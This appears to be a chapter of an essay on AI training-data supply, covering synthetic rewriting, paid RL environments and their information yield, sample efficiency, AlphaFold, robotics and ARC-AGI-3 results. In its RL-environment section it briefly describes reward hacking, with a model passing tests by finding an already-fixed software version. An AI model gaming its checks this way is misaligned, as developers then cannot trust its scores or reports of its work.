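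A company building the world's most capable model has no better model to do its rewriting. To simulate this, Roberts and colleagues limited themselves to 5 billion tokens of natural text, from web pages collected before 2023 to exclude most machine-written material. They used that text to train a rewriter the same size as the model that would be trained on its output, then taught it to follow rewriting instructions with 1,000 examples from GLM-5.2, a stronger model. The rewriter turned each document into a mathematical exposition, a table, a tutorial or a list of frequently asked questions.

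They repeated this for models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters, and rewrites beat the best result from natural text alone at every size. With natural text alone, loss began to rise after about three passes, sooner than Muennighoff and colleagues' work would suggest, but these models were very large for so little text. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the 3-billion-parameter model needed 60 billion tokens, but it had only 5 billion. As its compute budget grew from the equivalent of 3 passes to 24, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% to 71%. Rewrites helped with mathematics and code at every budget, but natural text alone was better for answering questions until the budget exceeded six passes.

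Models trained on the mixture also outperformed the models that did the rewriting, so a rewriter's ability doesn't limit that of the model trained on its text. This matters for the digitisation argument, which requires each generation of models to be able to surpass the last.

Roberts and colleagues' largest run had 22 billion parameters and as much natural text as it needed. It also used rewrites by SmolLM2, a model that other researchers had trained with about ten times as much compute. The scaling law predicted that the best share of rewrites would be 32%, and this share beat the three others they tried. It lowered the loss from 1.061 to 0.983 bits per byte on average.

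The breakdown by source suggests that much of the improvement came from SmolLM2's own training. About a third of it came from a single collection of computer code, and SmolLM2 had trained on much more code than the new model had. The rewrites made no difference on C4, the collection of ordinary English web pages. They also helped less when Roberts and colleagues switched to a better collection of natural text. The run is good evidence that a model of 22 billion parameters can benefit from rewrites, but not that rewrites can substitute for new text.

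According to Roberts and colleagues' summary, however, Qin and colleagues (2026) found that paraphrases help less as models grow, and projected that they would stop helping at about 7 billion parameters. Qin's team had tested models of at most 600 million parameters. The 22-billion-parameter run is only partial evidence against that projection, because its rewriter supplied knowledge as well as new wording. Roberts and colleagues also describe earlier work in which Qin and another group found that gains from synthetic mathematics text levelled off at around 300 billion tokens.

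### Where could new information come from?

Under the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing a text can't increase the information it carries about the world. If a model has seen only one collection of documents, anything true in its rewrites must come from those documents or be luck. Yet rewriting can produce useful training data, even when the model doing the rewriting was trained on the same text.

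Extra compute probably explains most of this. The theorem concerns what a reader with unlimited time could work out, but a model in training has very little time for each page. A list of the positions of 100 towns determines the 4,950 distances between them, but a model trained on the list may still be unable to give the distance between two towns. Writing out the distances adds no information but makes them easier to learn. The same applies to much of mathematics. The rewriter doesn't need to be large. RePro's rewriter, with 1 billion parameters, produced roughly twice the improvement of an earlier method that used one with 70 billion, which would be odd if the main benefit were the larger model's knowledge.

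Filtering can add information, but only as much as the judge has. Choosing the best of eight drafts adds at most three bits (log₂ 8 = 3), which reflect the judge's standards. Those bits can still make a large difference. SynPro closed 79% of the gap between repetition and fresh text with the reward for good writing, but only 26% without it. But the judges in both of Yu and Xiong's methods were models that had learned from other text, so this kind of filter brings in knowledge that somebody had already recorded. It can't establish whether a well-written claim about an unfamiliar disease is true.

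Data made by attempting tasks that have an outside check differs in kind from a rewritten web page, because the result of the attempt may be a fact that was in no document. Whether a program runs or crashes, or how an experiment turns out, does not depend on what anyone has written about it.

### How far the supply stretches

The most secure figure comes from tests on models with up to 9 billion parameters, in which training on the same text four times made it go 3.7 times as far. The best figure for rewriting and repetition together is about 18 times, for a model with 2 billion parameters. These models are very small by current standards. The model that would use up all public text would have 15 trillion parameters, about 1,700 times as many as the largest in the repetition tests.

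The two figures can't be applied directly to that stock either, because it already includes a factor of two to five for repetition. Even if the factor of 18 held for the largest models, it would stretch the 300 trillion tokens by only another 3.7 to 9 times. With training sets growing 2.4-fold a year, the text would then run out one and a half to two and a half years later. The delay would probably be shorter, because both methods show signs of working less well on larger models.

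Reusing and rewriting text is therefore enough to keep some gains coming from pretraining. Keeping the present pace is harder, because demand for text multiplies every year and quickly uses up any fixed increase in the supply. Rewriting also cannot recover skills that left no record.

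## Can money buy the data that is missing?

When no record of a skill exists, AI companies now pay people to make one. They buy demonstrations, in which an expert does a job and shows the steps, and reinforcement learning environments for a model to practise in. They also collect records of how customers use their products.

### Experts and customers

Developers pay people to write demonstrations, which a model learns from much as it learns from web pages, by predicting each next token. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes how doctors, lawyers and finance professionals take contracts, typically for at least three months, to design tasks, write solutions and decide how to score them.

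Experts often supply data on how a familiar product is made. A training set may contain plenty of finished financial models but no record of anyone building one. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to supply that missing data, according to Forethought.

Records of how customers use a product are cheaper, because customers create them while doing something else. Kourabi and Patel say that such data lets Cursor and Windsurf, which make programming tools, train competitive models without a large laboratory's resources. Records of other companies' internal work are harder to get. Forethought observes that AI developers now win business customers by promising never to train on their data. That data includes some of the records that would teach a model most about office work.

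### Learning from one bug

Suppose a shop's software calculated the wrong tax on refunds, and a programmer fixed it and added tests to make sure it stayed fixed. Someone building an environment for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can restore the code to its state just before the fix and keep the tests as a check.

1. The model gets a description of the bug and a sealed-off copy of the software, where it can open files, edit them and run programs.
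2. It makes 16 separate attempts, which differ because it picks each token partly at random.
3. After each attempt, the grader runs the tests. The attempt scores 1 if the tests that used to fail now pass and nothing else has broken, and 0 otherwise.
4. The training program subtracts the average score from each score. If two attempts out of 16 succeed, the average is 0.125, so each success counts as +0.875 and each failure as −0.125.
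5. The program adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely, in proportion to these numbers.

This is a simplified version of the method that *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) starts from. It gives every token in an attempt the same credit. If the model wasted an hour on the wrong file before fixing the bug, training rewards that hour too, and only many more attempts can correct that.

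If all 16 attempts fail, or all succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories for Epoch AI, and report that several wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. Demonstrations are useful partly because they raise the success rate high enough for this training to work.

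The check has to be automatic because there are so many attempts. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to train its V3.2 model. At 64 attempts per task, one pass through those tasks would produce about 1.6 million attempts. A programmer who took ten minutes to judge each attempt would need about 130 working years to judge them all.

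An environment also has to resist reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, for example by finding a later version of the software that already contains the fix. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named this resistance as the most important quality of an environment, and one founder said it takes "many many iterations" to achieve.

Few jobs come with anything like a software test. For a legal draft or a slide deck, developers can have another model grade the work against a rubric, a list of criteria usually supplied by experts. This extends the method to many more kinds of work, but it rewards work for meeting the rubric, even though that work may not satisfy a client.

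### How little each attempt teaches

A result of pass or fail carries very little information. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information in one result, measured in bits, is

H(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

The average information from an attempt reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the success rate, p, is 0.5. At a success rate of 1%, a success provides 6.6 bits but happens only once in a hundred attempts. Each failure provides only about 0.014 bits because failure was already likely. The average is 0.08 bits per attempt.

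| Success rate | Average information per attempt | Chance that 64 attempts include both a success and a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 99.9% |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits | 6% |

The formula is symmetrical, so a model that already succeeds 99% of the time also gets 0.08 bits per attempt. This is a problem for anyone trying to make a model reliable enough to work unsupervised.

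In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares reinforcement learning with pretraining. He estimates that for most of pretraining, each token of ordinary text gives a model about 3 bits of new information. In reinforcement learning, a model may write more than 10,000 tokens on a hard mathematics problem before finding out whether its answer is right. Ord guesses that it writes about a million on a programming task that would take a person an hour and a half. The result of that task gives the model at most 1 bit of information, while a million tokens of text would provide about 3 million bits in pretraining.

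In Khatri and colleagues' basic set-up, each update to the model drew on 768 attempts, 16 at each of 48 mathematics problems. An attempt could run to about 14,000 tokens, but the results of all 768 carried at most 768 bits of information, or 96 bytes, about the size of a short sentence in a text file.

The attempts are also expensive to generate. A model can process existing text many tokens at a time, but it has to write an attempt one token after another, which uses the hardware much less efficiently. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as "doubly inefficient" for these reasons.

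Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a model may learn less in pretraining. Partial credit can raise the limit in reinforcement learning, though he doubts that a model could use more than a few bits per attempt. Bits also differ in value. Knowing whether a repair worked is nearly always useful to someone learning to repair software, while much of the information in web text concerns details like the exact wording of a hasty comment.

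Reinforcement learning has nevertheless produced large gains in mathematics and programming. Pretraining teaches a model thousands of subjects that nobody had in mind, but Ord's best guess is that reinforcement learning loses this breadth, making a model very good at what it practises and doing less for everything else. If he is right, a developer who wants a model to be good at bookkeeping will have to buy bookkeeping tasks, and the same will be true of other kinds of work.

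### Does more practice keep helping?

Khatri and colleagues carried out the first large public study of how reinforcement learning improves with compute, using more than 400,000 hours of processor time. They found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the initial success rate, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and A is the ceiling the success rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

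In one set of their experiments, B was about 2. At that value, a run that has made half its total gain reaches 80% of the total with twice the compute, 94% with four times and 99% with ten times. After that, extra compute adds almost nothing. They also fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of a run on a model with 8 billion parameters and extended it to 100,000 hours, and the results followed it closely.

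This ceiling is a problem for Altman's claim that one can spend arbitrary amounts and keep getting gains, but only if compute is all that changes. The curve describes one model training on a fixed set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, so more compute meant repeating the same problems. Several other changes raised the ceiling. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, for instance, lifted it from 52% to 61% in one comparison. Allowing longer attempts also raised it, and a larger model passed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

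Khatri and colleagues did not measure how much new tasks raise the ceiling, and they left a scaling law that includes training data to future work. A developer therefore cannot use their study to estimate the benefit of buying another 10,000 tasks, whereas the Chinchilla law gives a rough estimate of the benefit of another trillion tokens of text.

Ord raises a separate objection in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, which estimates that reinforcement-learning compute has to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain a model gets from 100 times as much compute when it answers. He based the estimate on two charts that OpenAI published with its o1 model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) explains that 100 times more compute for answering raised o1's score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more for training raised it from about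 33% to 66%. Ord rounded the training slope to half the answering slope, so the same gain takes four tenfold increases in training compute instead of two. Without the rounding, the factor is about 4,000.

Epoch AI replies that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis and that the charts contain few data points. It also notes that, at much smaller scales than o1, Khatri and colleagues' best recipe gained more than twice as much from each tenfold increase in compute as an older method did. Doubling the slope would cut Ord's factor of 10,000 to 100. His exact figure is therefore weak, but he makes a good point that developers started from a very low base. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone after pretraining, and used less than 4% as much compute for the reinforcement learning as for the pretraining. From that base, developers can increase reinforcement learning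 compute tenfold with each model, but they can't keep doing so once it takes most of the budget.

If reinforcement learning attempts keep getting longer, each tenfold increase in compute brings a smaller gain, because the information per unit of compute keeps falling. Developers who want models to do month-long projects are pushing towards longer attempts. The small amount of information per attempt doesn't by itself explain a flatter slope. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining to learn the same thing, the curve would move sideways, and each tenfold increase would still bring the same gain.

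### What the data costs

Most of the prices below come from Barber and Denain's interviews. The price of a simple copy of a website comes from Kourabi and Patel, who say that OpenAI has bought hundreds of such copies.

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a simple website for a model to practise on | About $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
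| Exclusive use of an environment | Four to five times the ordinary price |

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that the price of a task ought to rise. They expected attempts to reach about 500,000 tokens within a year. At $15 per million tokens, the price of using Grok 4 at the time, 64 attempts would cost

0.5 × $15 × 64 = $480

Using the task in five training runs would bring the total compute cost to $2,400. They argue that it would be foolish to spend that much on a $100 task that teaches the model little. Their company, Mechanize, sells expensive environments, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound if the token counts are right. Each run's 64 attempts cost $480 and yield at most 64 bits of information, or $7.50 a bit. At a 1% success rate, they yield about 5 bits, at over $90 each.

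Spending on this data is already large, though well below spending on compute. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with OpenAI's projected spending of about $19 billion on research compute in 2026.

willdepue puts total spending across outside vendors at roughly $7 billion a year and predicts that it will exceed $100 billion a year by 2030. The essay's stated basis is that growth of more than tenfold is "quite reasonable". Tenfold growth would give only $70 billion. Passing $100 billion takes more than fourteenfold growth, which means almost doubling every year from 2026 to 2030. The other support is an analogy: companies will spend trillions on compute, and data matters as much, so they should spend hundreds of billions on data. That is an argument about what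 would be sensible, and the prediction also needs sellers who can deliver.

Producing this data is already difficult. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't that hard, but keeping quality up while producing more is the number one bottleneck. Someone has to check that each task is solvable, that its grader can't be fooled, and that contractors aren't having a language model do the work. Doubling the budget doesn't immediately double the number of people who can supervise this.

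Outside software, a single attempt can be expensive. Kourabi and Patel say that one biological experiment can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars and take hours, and that many take days. At $1,000 each, 64 attempts would cost $64,000.

### Is automation limited by data collection?

willdepue draws a strong conclusion from all this, that the speed at which AI automates the economy will be "directly rate-limited by our ability to collect data about it". On this view, pretraining and reinforcement learning are already good enough for most economically valuable work, given more compute and small improvements in method. What developers lack is a record of every application, procedure and unusual case, many of which exist only in private files or in somebody's head.

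This would also explain why companies might pay more for data as they run out of obvious things to buy. Suppose a job consists of 100 kinds of task and a model can do 99 of them. The employer still needs a person for the last one, and may have to employ them full time. Data that lets the model do the last task could then be worth most of a salary, even though it adds only one percentage point to the model's coverage of the job.

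willdepue adds that today's models would surely be as good at accounting or legal advice as they are at software engineering if developers had equally good data for them. Nobody has run that experiment. The broader claim also assumes that models will go on needing far more examples than people do, and that the records can't be replaced by something a computer generates. Other writers dispute both assumptions.

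### A childhood of 200 million words

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Sutskever and Amodei (not Dylan Patel, Kourabi's co-author), thinks poor sample efficiency is the central weakness of current AI. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he estimates that a person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood, whereas he says leading models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions. Llama 4 Behemoth's 30 trillion tokens are 150,000 times his estimate for a person.

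The comparison isn't quite fair, since no child learns law, chemistry and dozens of languages from those 200 million tokens. Some of the extra text gives the model that breadth. But Patel points out that the gap persists after pretraining, when a model already has broad general knowledge. An educated person can learn another programming language without help from hundreds of experts, but by his account developers need example answers and scoring criteria from that many for each new skill they add to a model.

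The human genome is too small to store a trained network, though it could store a good method of learning. In answer to the common claim that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining for us, Patel notes that the genome is about 3 gigabytes, of which 1% to 2% codes for proteins, while leading models take up terabytes. People also see and touch the world, and counting those experiences might raise the total data a person learns from to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. But people born blind or deaf miss much of this and are just as intelligent.

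Another reply is that larger models learn more from each token, and the brain has perhaps 100 trillion connections against a few trillion parameters in a leading model. The Chinchilla formula gives a limit on how much this could help. Take a model with the best split between size and data, trained on D tokens, and ask how few tokens D′ would give the same loss if the model were infinitely large. The data term would have to equal the old size and data terms together:

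B/D′^β = A/N^α + B/D^β

At the best split, the size term is β/α times the data term, so

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

This comes to 8.5 on the original constants and 7.1 on the re-estimate, in line with the factor of about 10 that Patel gives. An infinitely large model would therefore close almost none of a gap of 150,000. The limit relies on a formula that may not hold so far from the experiments. It also concerns loss on text, which may not reflect how quickly a model learns a new job. Still, it gives good reason to doubt that size alone will make models learn like people.

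Patel doesn't think poor sample efficiency makes the present approach unprofitable. A student who had to read every public program on GitHub before writing one would not be worth teaching, but an AI developer trains a model once and can use the result in billions of sessions. If teaching a skill costs $10 million and customers use it 10 million times, the training adds $1 to the cost of each use. Poor sample efficiency is a much bigger handicap for rare work, where the cost is spread over few uses, and for work that keeps presenting new problems.

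The AI researcher Nathan Lambert replied that worrying about sample efficiency is like planning a career around your weaknesses. He wrote that the brain proves a more efficient learner is possible, but that building one might take $100 trillion of research. Existing technology can already transform the economy, he argued, so companies should push it as far as it will go. Patel agreed that they should, and said he was asking what that technology would still lack compared with human-level AI. The two positions are compatible. Lambert's argument is a reason to expect continued gains from buying data, but not to expect that buying data will produce AI that matches people at everything.

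### Skills that need practice in the world

Even a more efficient learner needs data. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that for most tasks of interest, the relevant data doesn't exist in any form a developer could use. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed warns readers to expect "bombastic claims", but his argument is careful.

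He starts from the difference between describing a task and doing it. A program on GitHub is what a programmer is supposed to produce, but a biography of a president contains very little of what a person would need to practise to win an election. Training a model on such descriptions, he suggests, is like training a chess program on commentary without any games.

A computer can't simulate the missing practice, because a simulated customer will behave as its designer thinks customers behave, and a company launches a product partly to find out whether that is true. This resembles Hayek's point about knowledge scattered across the economy, except that some of the knowledge doesn't exist until people make their choices. A model trained against simulated customers would learn to do well in the simulation, which might not carry over to real customers. Reed cites a finding that even in programming,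 where checking is unusually easy, the people who maintain software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept.

Reed concludes that AI has to work in the economy, at the speed of the economy, before it can become very good at most of what happens there, though he still expects superintelligence eventually. But his claim that sample efficiency won't help is too strong. A new employee also starts without any record of that particular job, and learns it within weeks from instructions, mistakes and colleagues. A model that learned as efficiently could do the same wherever an employer let it try. It would need practice in the world, as Reed says, but perhaps no more than a person does, and its copies could share what each learned.

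### Could AI learn to need less data?

In an essay, Forethought predicts that AI systems will take over AI research and find a learning method at least as efficient as a person's. Developers would then need only as much data about each job as a trainee does. If 1,000 people in one occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would produce over 300 years of experience. Covering 1,000 occupations this way would take a million participants, which would be a huge project but not an impossible one.

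Reed and Forethought disagree about whether AI could find such a method inside a data centre. Reed doubts that anyone could tell a good method from a bad one without a wide range of real problems to test them on. Forethought replies that a trained network may transfer badly from one task to another while the method that trained it transfers well. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the same learning algorithm, AlphaZero, mastered both games. The transformer was designed for text but also works for images and sound. The human ability to learn evolved for life on the savannah, and people now use it to do string theory.

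These are good examples of methods transferring. They are weaker evidence that researchers would find the particular method without real-world feedback, because they could see that AlphaZero worked on Go and that transformers worked on images. Forethought partly addresses this problem by proposing to develop a method on some digital tasks and test it on very different ones, along with a few real jobs.

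Forethought accepts that data shortages will slow progress. When AI systems invent new techniques, there will be no textbooks or discussion forums to teach them how to use those techniques, and once AI is better than the best experts, nobody will be able to supply better demonstrations. Forethought argues that these shortages lengthen every step by about the same proportion, so progress still accelerates. For example, if successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, a 50% slowdown makes them take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. But if the shortages multiplied those original times by one, two and four, each improvement would take 12 months and progress would no longer accelerate. Forethought gives reasons for expecting a constant slowdown but no measurements.

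Its reassurance also applies only after AI research has been automated. Forethought concedes that a lack of data could significantly delay that automation, especially if skills from reinforcement learning continue to transfer poorly. Even then, the reassurance depends on companies sharing their records. Forethought expects AI developers to pay very well for them, or to offer each company a private model that its competitors can't use. But it recognises that owners may hold out, employees may resist being replaced, and customers may not trust the developer to keep its word.

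### What is left of the first premise

In pretraining, digitisation provided both the material and the correct answers, at almost no cost to the developer. For a new skill, the developer has to pay people to demonstrate it or build an environment for practising it, and to decide what counts as success. Only then does digital copying become useful again, because a company can reuse an environment for later models and run thousands of copies at once without paying the builder again for each attempt.

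The argument's first premise therefore depends on its fifth, the supply of money. Some further gains require only modest sums. At $1,000 a task, $1 billion buys a million tasks, about 40 times the number of coding tasks DeepSeek used for V3.2. Keeping the present pace is harder, because developers have to buy more tasks each year while the easy ones run out and the rest need scarcer experts.

For AI to match people at everything, there must also be a way to check its work on everything. Amodei counts hard-to-verify tasks among his main doubts, and a larger budget solves only part of that problem. It can pay for better rubrics, more graders and more experiments, but a developer still can't find out this year whether a model's ten-year business plan has worked.

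## Is AI progress fastest where the records are richest?

Companies need to buy data only where no good record already exists, so comparing fields can test the digitisation argument. If digital records drive progress, AI should have advanced first in fields with large records and should lag in fields without them. Protein science and robotics fit this prediction well. Board games don't, and at first sight neither does a set of puzzles designed to be unfamiliar to everyone.

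### The shapes of proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and that shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding one protein's shape by experiment takes months or years. Since 1971 biologists have deposited their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. According to *Structural biology*, the archive held more than 170,000 structures when DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Many of these structures were of the same proteins, and Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, put the number of different proteins at around 100,000.

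Jumper's team at DeepMind used the archive much as developers of language models use text, training a network to predict where the atoms of each deposited protein are. The network also received the sequences of related proteins, partly from a database of 2.2 billion sequences. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as species evolve, so these sequences contain hints about the shape. The team then used a trained network to predict shapes for 355,993 sequences. They trained a new network from scratch, drawing three quarters of its examples from those predictions and a quarter from the archive.

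AlphaFold 2 competed in a blind competition in 2020 to predict newly solved protein structures that had not been published. Its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. Its accuracy fell substantially for proteins with fewer than about 30 related proteins on record, but having more than 100 made little further difference.

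This is good evidence for the digitisation argument, but the archive is small compared with the text used to train language models. If the average protein has about 300 amino acids, 100,000 proteins contain 30 million amino acids, or one for every 500,000 tokens Meta used to train Llama 3. The archive was so useful because every entry paired a question (the protein's amino acid sequence) with its answer (the protein's structure).

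DeepMind's rivals could use the same archive, and several also used the database of 2.2 billion sequences, but their predictions were much less accurate. Jumper and colleagues attribute DeepMind's accuracy to a redesigned network that had knowledge of geometry and physics built in and learned far more efficiently from the limited data.

### Robots that handle objects

Robotics has no comparable archive. A robot has to learn which motor commands to send when its cameras show a particular scene, and hardly anyone has recorded the two together. Goldberg (2025) estimates in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* that a person would take about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images that developers use to train a large model. The largest robot dataset he knew of contained about one year of data.

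Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, took the figure of 100,000 years from a post by an engineer at the company Physical Intelligence. It seems about right, since someone reading 240 words a minute, day and night, would need around 90,000 years to read Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens.

His remark that a general-purpose robot would take another 100,000 years assumes that collection never speeds up. If the largest dataset doubled every year, it would catch up in about 17 years, and it has already grown faster than that. The start-up Generalist AI said in November 2025 that it had 270,000 hours, or about 31 years, of recordings of objects being handled in the real world, which puts the gap closer to 3,000 to one. Nobody knows whether a robot needs as many hours as a language model, so the ratio can't reliably predict when a general-purpose robot will arrive.

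Developers have tried to get round the shortage with simulation and online video. Simulation works well for robots that walk or fly, but it is unreliable for handling objects because the result depends on friction and tiny deformations that are very hard to measure or model. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, including a lot of cooking and laundry. That gives robotics a large record of people using their hands, but researchers can't yet recover finger movements from flat images accurately enough to give robots the information they most need.

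Goldberg recommends using conventional engineering to make robots good enough for narrow jobs, then learning from the data they collect. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years from robots sorting packages. But a general-purpose robot needs data from a wider variety of tasks, objects and surroundings.

In a January 2026 interview, published as *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026), Goldberg still blamed a shortage of training data for the gap between robotics and chatbots. Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of Nvidia are more optimistic. According to The Robot Report, they expect the methods behind chatbots to produce humanoid robots that can perform surgery or replace factory workers within a few years. Each of the three has a business that would benefit if he were right.

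### Does AI need new ideas or new datasets?

In 2025 the AI researcher Jack Morris turned the importance of records into a general claim, in an essay republished as Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI*. He argued that the big breakthroughs happened because developers gained access to new sources of data. MBI Deep Dives' *The Salience of Data* quotes his four examples:

- AlexNet made use of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.
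- The transformer made use of the text on the web.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback made use of people's judgements about which answers were better.
- Reasoning models made use of verifiers, such as calculators and compilers, that can check an answer.

He concluded that the next breakthrough will come from another new source, possibly video, and not from a better kind of network.

The transformer is a difficult case for him. Google's trillion-word corpus of 2006 held more than four times as much text as OpenAI later used to train GPT-3, yet Halevy and colleagues still thought the method was missing. The web kept growing, and GPT-3 also needed far more computing power than anyone had in 2006. But the text existed for more than a decade before developers had a network that could use it well.

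An earlier essay by the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross, *Datasets Over Algorithms* (Edge, 2016), had the same problem. He suggested that existing algorithms might already be enough for machines to pass standard exams within a few years, given the right training data. Machines now pass such exams, but they use the transformer, which appeared in 2017.

Reasoning models fit Morris's claim even less well, because compilers have existed since the 1950s and aren't a dataset. A compiler becomes a source of training data only when a model can write programs worth checking and developers have a method for training it on the results. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests how well AI copes with unfamiliar problems, reports that as of March 2026, language models without a reasoning stage still did poorly on its first puzzle test, despite years of growth in their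 size and training data. It describes reasoning at the time of answering as the key innovation.

James Betker, an engineer at OpenAI, has offered a better defence of datasets. MBI Deep Dives quotes his 2023 observation that models trained for long enough on the same data end up much the same, whatever their design, so design affects only efficiency. That could be true and ideas could still matter a great deal, because nobody will pay to train a design that needs a thousand times as much compute to get the same result. Morris is probably right that developers should look for unused sources of data, but his examples don't show that new ideas are unnecessary.

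### AlphaZero

In 2017 David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) without seeing any games played by people. They gave it the rules, and it began by playing random moves against itself. Before each move, a search program tried several hundred continuations, using a network's estimates of which moves were promising and who was winning. Training then adjusted the network to better predict the moves the search had rated best and the result of the game. A better network improved the search, which produced better examples for the next round of training.

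AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. After about four hours it was stronger than Stockfish, then one of the best chess programs. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised processors to generate the games, so compute entirely replaced records of human play as the source of training data.

DeepMind had also run a direct comparison using AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program that played only Go. One network learned from human experts' moves, and another of the same design learned by playing itself. The network trained on human moves was better at predicting a professional's next move, but within a day of training the self-taught network was the stronger player.

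This shows that AI doesn't always need a record of human skill. It works because a computer can play out any move exactly and identify the winner with very little computation. Hardly any paid work can be simulated and judged this way, and Reed's objection to simulated customers applies to most of the possible exceptions.

### Puzzles that are new to everyone

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is a collection of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell, but nobody explains the rules or the goal.

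The foundation tried to prevent models from relying on what they had seen before. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The designers treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs. They published only 25 games and deliberately made the other 110 different from those. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation included it only if at least two finished it on their own.

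The test measures how much experience a player needs to work out a game. If a typical successful person finishes a level in h actions and a model takes a, the model scores

(h/a)²

for that level, up to a cap. Taking twice as many actions as the person earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. An unfinished level earns nothing, and later levels count for more.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best score was 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. After the foundation revised the scoring in April, partly by comparing models with a typical successful player instead of the second-best, the best score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. The foundation stopped each run at five times the human number of actions. A model that finished every level just inside that limit would have scored 4%, so the early models finished almost none of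 the levels.

Scores then rose quickly, reaching 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026) and 62.7% for Astra in September (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). A model could score 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than a person, or by finishing fewer levels more efficiently. The score doesn't account for cost, which was about $475 a game for Astra, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted.

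ARC Prize also reports a score of 99.9% for Astra on the same private games. The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model, and the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises long histories, using features that OpenAI designed.

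Memory of this kind makes a large difference. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the same two features raised an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% on the private games, although Sol had used the Standard harness. The gap between those two scores therefore reflects both a better model and better memory. The 99.9% is still a legitimate result. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use.

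By mid-November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7% and Gemini 4 Argon at 97.5%. These models probably used their makers' own memory features, so their scores are better compared with Astra's 99.9% than with its 62.7%. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines Lab, scored only 2.55%, though it was within two percentage points of the leaders on ARC Prize's original test. All these developers can copy the public web, so the gap must come from something else, such as model size, reinforcement learning or the harness.

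### How new were the puzzles?

Although the games were new, Anthropic developed Opus 5 after their format became public, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that the company could have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, Guanghan Ning's private test of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. This evidence doesn't show whether Anthropic trained Opus 5 on similar puzzles.

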